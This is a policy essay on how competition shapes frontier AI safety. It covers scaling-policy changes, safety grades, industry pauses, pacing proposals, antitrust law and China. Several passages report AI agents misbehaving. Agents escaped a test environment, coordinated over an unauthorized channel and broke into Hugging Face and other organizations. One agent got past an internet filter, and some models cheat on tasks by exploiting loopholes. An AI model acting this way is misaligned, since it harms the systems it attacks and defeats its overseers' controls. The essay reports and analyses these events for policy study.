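| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
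| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

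The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. It describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic could still choose to wait. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the independent trust that picks most of the board must approve the report justifying the decision.

Anthropic does not define a "significant lead". Since 2024 the best model has usually kept first place for only a few weeks, so the first situation may never arise unless one company gains a large lead by automating its research. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the last of these versions, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still includes the appendix.

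In its new policy, Anthropic gives competition as a reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation of what its rivals might do.

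In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on governments to bind everyone.
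- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had judged the highest standard of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible".

Competition affects the third reason only indirectly. A company with no rivals could not meet an impossible standard either, but it could stop and wait until it became possible. In May 2025, Anthropic had met the previous level of safeguards alone, at what it called a reasonable cost. It rewrote the rules before they became expensive to follow, and it could have had a commercial motive as well as the reasons it gave.

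The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to restore its old promise. One wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other companies had followed Anthropic's example, so the retreat could plausibly weaken their rules in future, but it cannot explain the clauses that Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted a year earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The written rules are less permissive than that. OpenAI still forbids the release of a "High" model without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic must explain publicly why a model's benefits justify its risks, though this may be all the new policy requires in cases where the old one committed the company to stop.

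### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six weeks after loosening its rules, Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50. Anthropic restricted access mainly so that the selected organizations could repair their software first.

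This suggests that competition does not always force a company to release what it has. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public while OpenAI and Google were close behind, even though its new policy did not require it to. But it had other reasons to hold the model back, since a wave of attacks by its own customers would have been a legal and political disaster, and the restraint brought it a great deal of favourable attention. Anthropic also limited only access to the model, not further development, and it released a safeguarded successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

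The American government initiated the restrictions that followed. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked it to. These cases provide little evidence about whether a company would hold back on its own.

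### Large differences between companies

If competition pushed every company down to the level of the least careful, their safety records should look alike. The Future of Life Institute's index provides a rough test. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 measures, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are the results for the five American companies, with the overall score in brackets (an A is worth 4):

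| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Assessing risks | Safety framework | Plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |

Anthropic's safety score is four times xAI's, so the companies have clearly not all fallen to the same low standard. Meta's score improved while the company was struggling to catch up, although on a simple theory of racing it would have been expected to cut corners. Anthropic has the best grade and more revenue than OpenAI, so being more careful than its rivals has not visibly ruined its business.

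The companies' grades could vary widely and still have fallen overall. Of the eight companies graded before, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and only Meta got a higher one. OpenAI's drop means little, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute also added two measures, one on serious incidents and one on military use, which may have lowered some grades even where companies did not change how they test their models.

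The grades are opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. xAI and three other companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes developers whose models anyone can download and adapt. The experts also relied heavily on published policies, which companies may not follow well.

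Tests of the models themselves show large differences too. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published results on how often models cheat, for instance by exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without completing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's two best models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Yet Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers, who succeeded less than 3% of the time.

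Competition can improve this kind of safety, because a model that cheats or obeys a hacker is a worse product. Customers have much less reason to care whether a developer checked how much its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The most direct check is a trial in which some volunteers attempt related but harmless tasks with the model's help and others without it. According to the institute, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it examined.

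## The attempts to slow down in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed some of their AI work for safety reasons. Several industry leaders also called for a slowdown that would bind their rivals, which no company could impose alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the employees' letter

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A week later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and that they had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking ability. The evaluation organization METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe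 da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran his own company. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

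The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their argument that no single company or country could slow development alone. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This claim is more convincing from hundreds of ordinary employees than from a chief executive, who would find it convenient. Many of the employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

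OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but said in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Two days after the letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that it was too risky for any laboratory to "pull the brake alone". (A prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem with two parties.) OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training within weeks.

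### What the companies stopped

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating raises its score. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It continued to sell its existing models and began releasing a new one, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

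In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and was no longer running them with access to tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

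The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to Exame, and Reuters, summarizing the Journal's report, said it did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI gave up the public release of a new flagship while its rivals were releasing theirs. No company had publicly done as much on safety grounds before, except perhaps Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview.

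Two other delays are harder to assess. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The Kyrgyz news site 24.kg reported in *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом* that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If that is right, it is the most direct slowdown of the year, because it delays the development of a more capable model and not only its release.

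No company stopped all its work. A pause in one kind of training frees staff and compute for other research, so it may slow a company less than one would expect from the announcement. Between its two pauses, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki was hoping for a slowdown at the same time.

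OpenAI seems to have moved some effort to safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the staff time the company documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. (Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.) But a growing company can record more hours on everything, so this figure alone does not show that safety work grew faster than other research.

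### Amodei's three proposals

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though getting them to agree could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published an essay on 12 September, the day after that report.

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not capable enough. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

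1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step depends heavily on the first. A company that agrees to a limit needs to know that its rivals are keeping to it, and evaluators inside each company could check this. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

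He did not propose to halt training. When an open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, he had thought the idea made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce those dangers.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support on the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for xAI. He had also signed the 2023 letter, a few months before he founded xAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

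According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moved. A company could keep releasing models every few weeks and still claim that it was pacing itself and that safety determined its speed.

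Zuckerberg was the main dissenter. On 15 September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay. Meta was behind, and a limit on the leaders might have helped it catch up, so his objection was not obviously self-serving. But he may have expected limits to lead to regulation.

### Whether slowing down cost the companies anything

The companies that called for a slowdown continued to release models:

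| Company | Stopped or delayed | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training in August; most work on its top models from late September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September; GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Anthropic | Some tests and training in August; reportedly, its next model by six weeks | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September; Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |
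| Meta | A Muse model | Muse assistant, September; Muse Wonder, October |
| Google | None reported | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September |

OpenAI gave up more than the others. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The essay also argues for shared limits so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, and that argument is stronger if the pause set OpenAI back a long way.

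The public evidence suggests that the pauses harmed OpenAI's business only modestly. OpenAI shelved a model due in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. In September, heavy use of Astra strained OpenAI's computers so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, so few customers can have left over the August pause. Its third-quarter revenue covers only the first few days of the September pause, but investors valued the company almost 50% higher late in the year than in March.

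OpenAI's technical position is harder to judge. It might have ranked higher in the autumn with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which led one widely used ranking, three days before OpenAI announced the broader pause, so the pause cannot explain why OpenAI was already behind.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its place, but much weaker evidence about a six-month pause. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks, so a two-week delay was unlikely to change the order much. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their work at about the same time, so each risked losing less ground to the other. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, and no company has tried anything close to that alone.

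Amodei thinks caution can also bring an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes how Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He believes it works best for the company in front, though he concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that it could set a good example from second place.

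### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law lets a company decide how fast to develop its products but can forbid rivals from making that decision together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers benefit when companies compete on quality as well as price, so an agreement to improve products more slowly can be as unlawful as an agreement to raise prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the case ended in a settlement.

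A good motive does not always make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court ruled that competitors could not justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The argument for a joint slowdown in AI is close to the one the court rejected.

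Rivals can still do some safety work together. Many industries write common safety standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. An agreement to run the same test before releasing a model is therefore less legally risky than an agreement not to release one before June.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies agreed to slow development and so made the subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that their main evidence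 is the replies to Amodei on 12 September, but that they date the coordination from the employees' letter in July.

The plaintiffs accept that each AI company may slow down by itself, and object only to the "shortcut" of doing it collectively, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also don't mind if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) points out. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even when rivals ask for rules that would benefit them.

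The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with an essay, but none of them named a model, a date or a limit in his reply. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the week after that. Subscribers would also have to show what they lost. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though, because successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Careful lawyers may tell executives not to discuss their schedules with rivals.

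The plaintiffs' alternative works only for companies willing to go first. If two firms would each run a longer safety test only if the other did too, as in the middle range of the two-firm example, the right to do it alone helps neither. OpenAI's pauses suggest that companies have more freedom to go first than they admit, at least for a few weeks.

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but did not need to wait for an exemption to start. They may have meant different things. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in each company's safety, for which evaluators and shared standards may be enough. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, which carry a much greater legal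 risk.

A waiver might not solve the problem either, because subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department said that it did not intend to. Congress could give stronger protection by writing an exemption into law.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a way for AI developers to pause together. A developer would pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would then learn of the result and pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. Under such a scheme, the July break-in might have stopped tests of hacking agents at Anthropic and Google too. Public pressure, an agreement, a shared auditor or a law could get developers to follow it. A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

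The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios says it concerns AI safety, so it may have little to do with the alleged agreement.

### Objections from critics, smaller firms and Trump

Some critics agree that AI needs to slow down but do not trust the companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote his essay. It was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. A limit that everyone accepted might have preserved its lead.

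This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the limit. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He has written that self-regulation by large technology companies should not be trusted as a complete solution. In November he proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pacing of frontier AI as a whole. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. He and Karpf disagree less about whether to regulate than about how much influence Amodei should have.

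Rules written around the leaders could be too expensive for smaller developers. Anthropic can easily afford a team of evaluators and a long risk report, but a start-up may not. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. A limit on models' abilities would bind the leaders first and give the others time to catch up, though it would also stop a newcomer from overtaking them.

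Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Tom's Hardware reported that he called the fear that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the fear is a hoax, a slowdown has no purpose. His claim about winning is a weaker objection, because winning would be of little use to a country that could not control the AI it had built.

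### The China objection

The most common practical argument against a slowdown is that Chinese companies would carry on if American companies stopped. The United States could then lose its lead, and an authoritarian government with fewer safeguards might end up controlling the most capable systems.

Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect its models from theft, and prevent unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which lets a company that is behind copy some of a leader's progress cheaply.

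How much time the United States could spare depends on the size of its lead over China. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for downloadable models, many of the best of which are Chinese, is a rough guide. A complete halt of two weeks would use up about an eighth of that lead, which seems acceptable if it allowed a serious fault to be fixed. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is several times longer than the lead, so he can't assume that American companies could safely gain it unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.

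The calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they will also slow down when American companies release fewer models for them to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when measured by China's ability to advance the frontier itself rather than follow. Rendall and colleagues found no sign that the Chinese government was determined to race to superintelligence. But none of this shows what China would do if it suddenly had a chance to lead.

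Chinese state media made the opposite complaint, that the slowdown was a plan to keep China behind. The Global Times described it as an attempt to protect an American monopoly. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", a remark quoted by Tom's Hardware. Amodei's third step does include China, but he also proposes to restrict its chips. If the Chinese government believes the slowdown is meant to hold China back, it has little reason to slow its own development.

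After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline won't by itself slow either country, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, as might have happened if the agents in July had broken into a Chinese company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Trump had dismissed the danger, but on 29 September he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It brings the industry closer to Amodei's first step than to his second.

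Anthropic began to carry out its own promise in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR sent six people, who have office space, company computers and most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. They can publish their findings without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work.

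This is much better than a company reporting on itself. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company skipped a step in training, but one working inside the company might. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully kept it. Giving evaluators the same access as employees would expose valuable secrets, and he finds that the companies have withheld some access for that reason. The evaluators can warn the public, but they have no power to stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

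### A common limit on ability

To slow down together, companies would have to agree on what to measure. In October, Altman presented three proposals from across the industry to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers choose a common measure of ability and agree not to pass a certain level until they could monitor their models better.

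He suggests measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is *−ln p*. The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e^L*. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
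| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The probabilities are calculated assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear around the level in the last row, though he does not know what they would be. That level is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants companies to adopt.

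The measure has two serious weaknesses. Companies use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores can be compared only if every model takes the same test. And perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of improvements in later training. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

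By publishing the scores, OpenAI also showed its competitors more clearly where it stood. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Such disclosure is unusual for a company in a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams can become less careful when they know exactly how close a rival is.

Pachocki announced no agreement with any other company in his essay. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were still asking their competitors for one.
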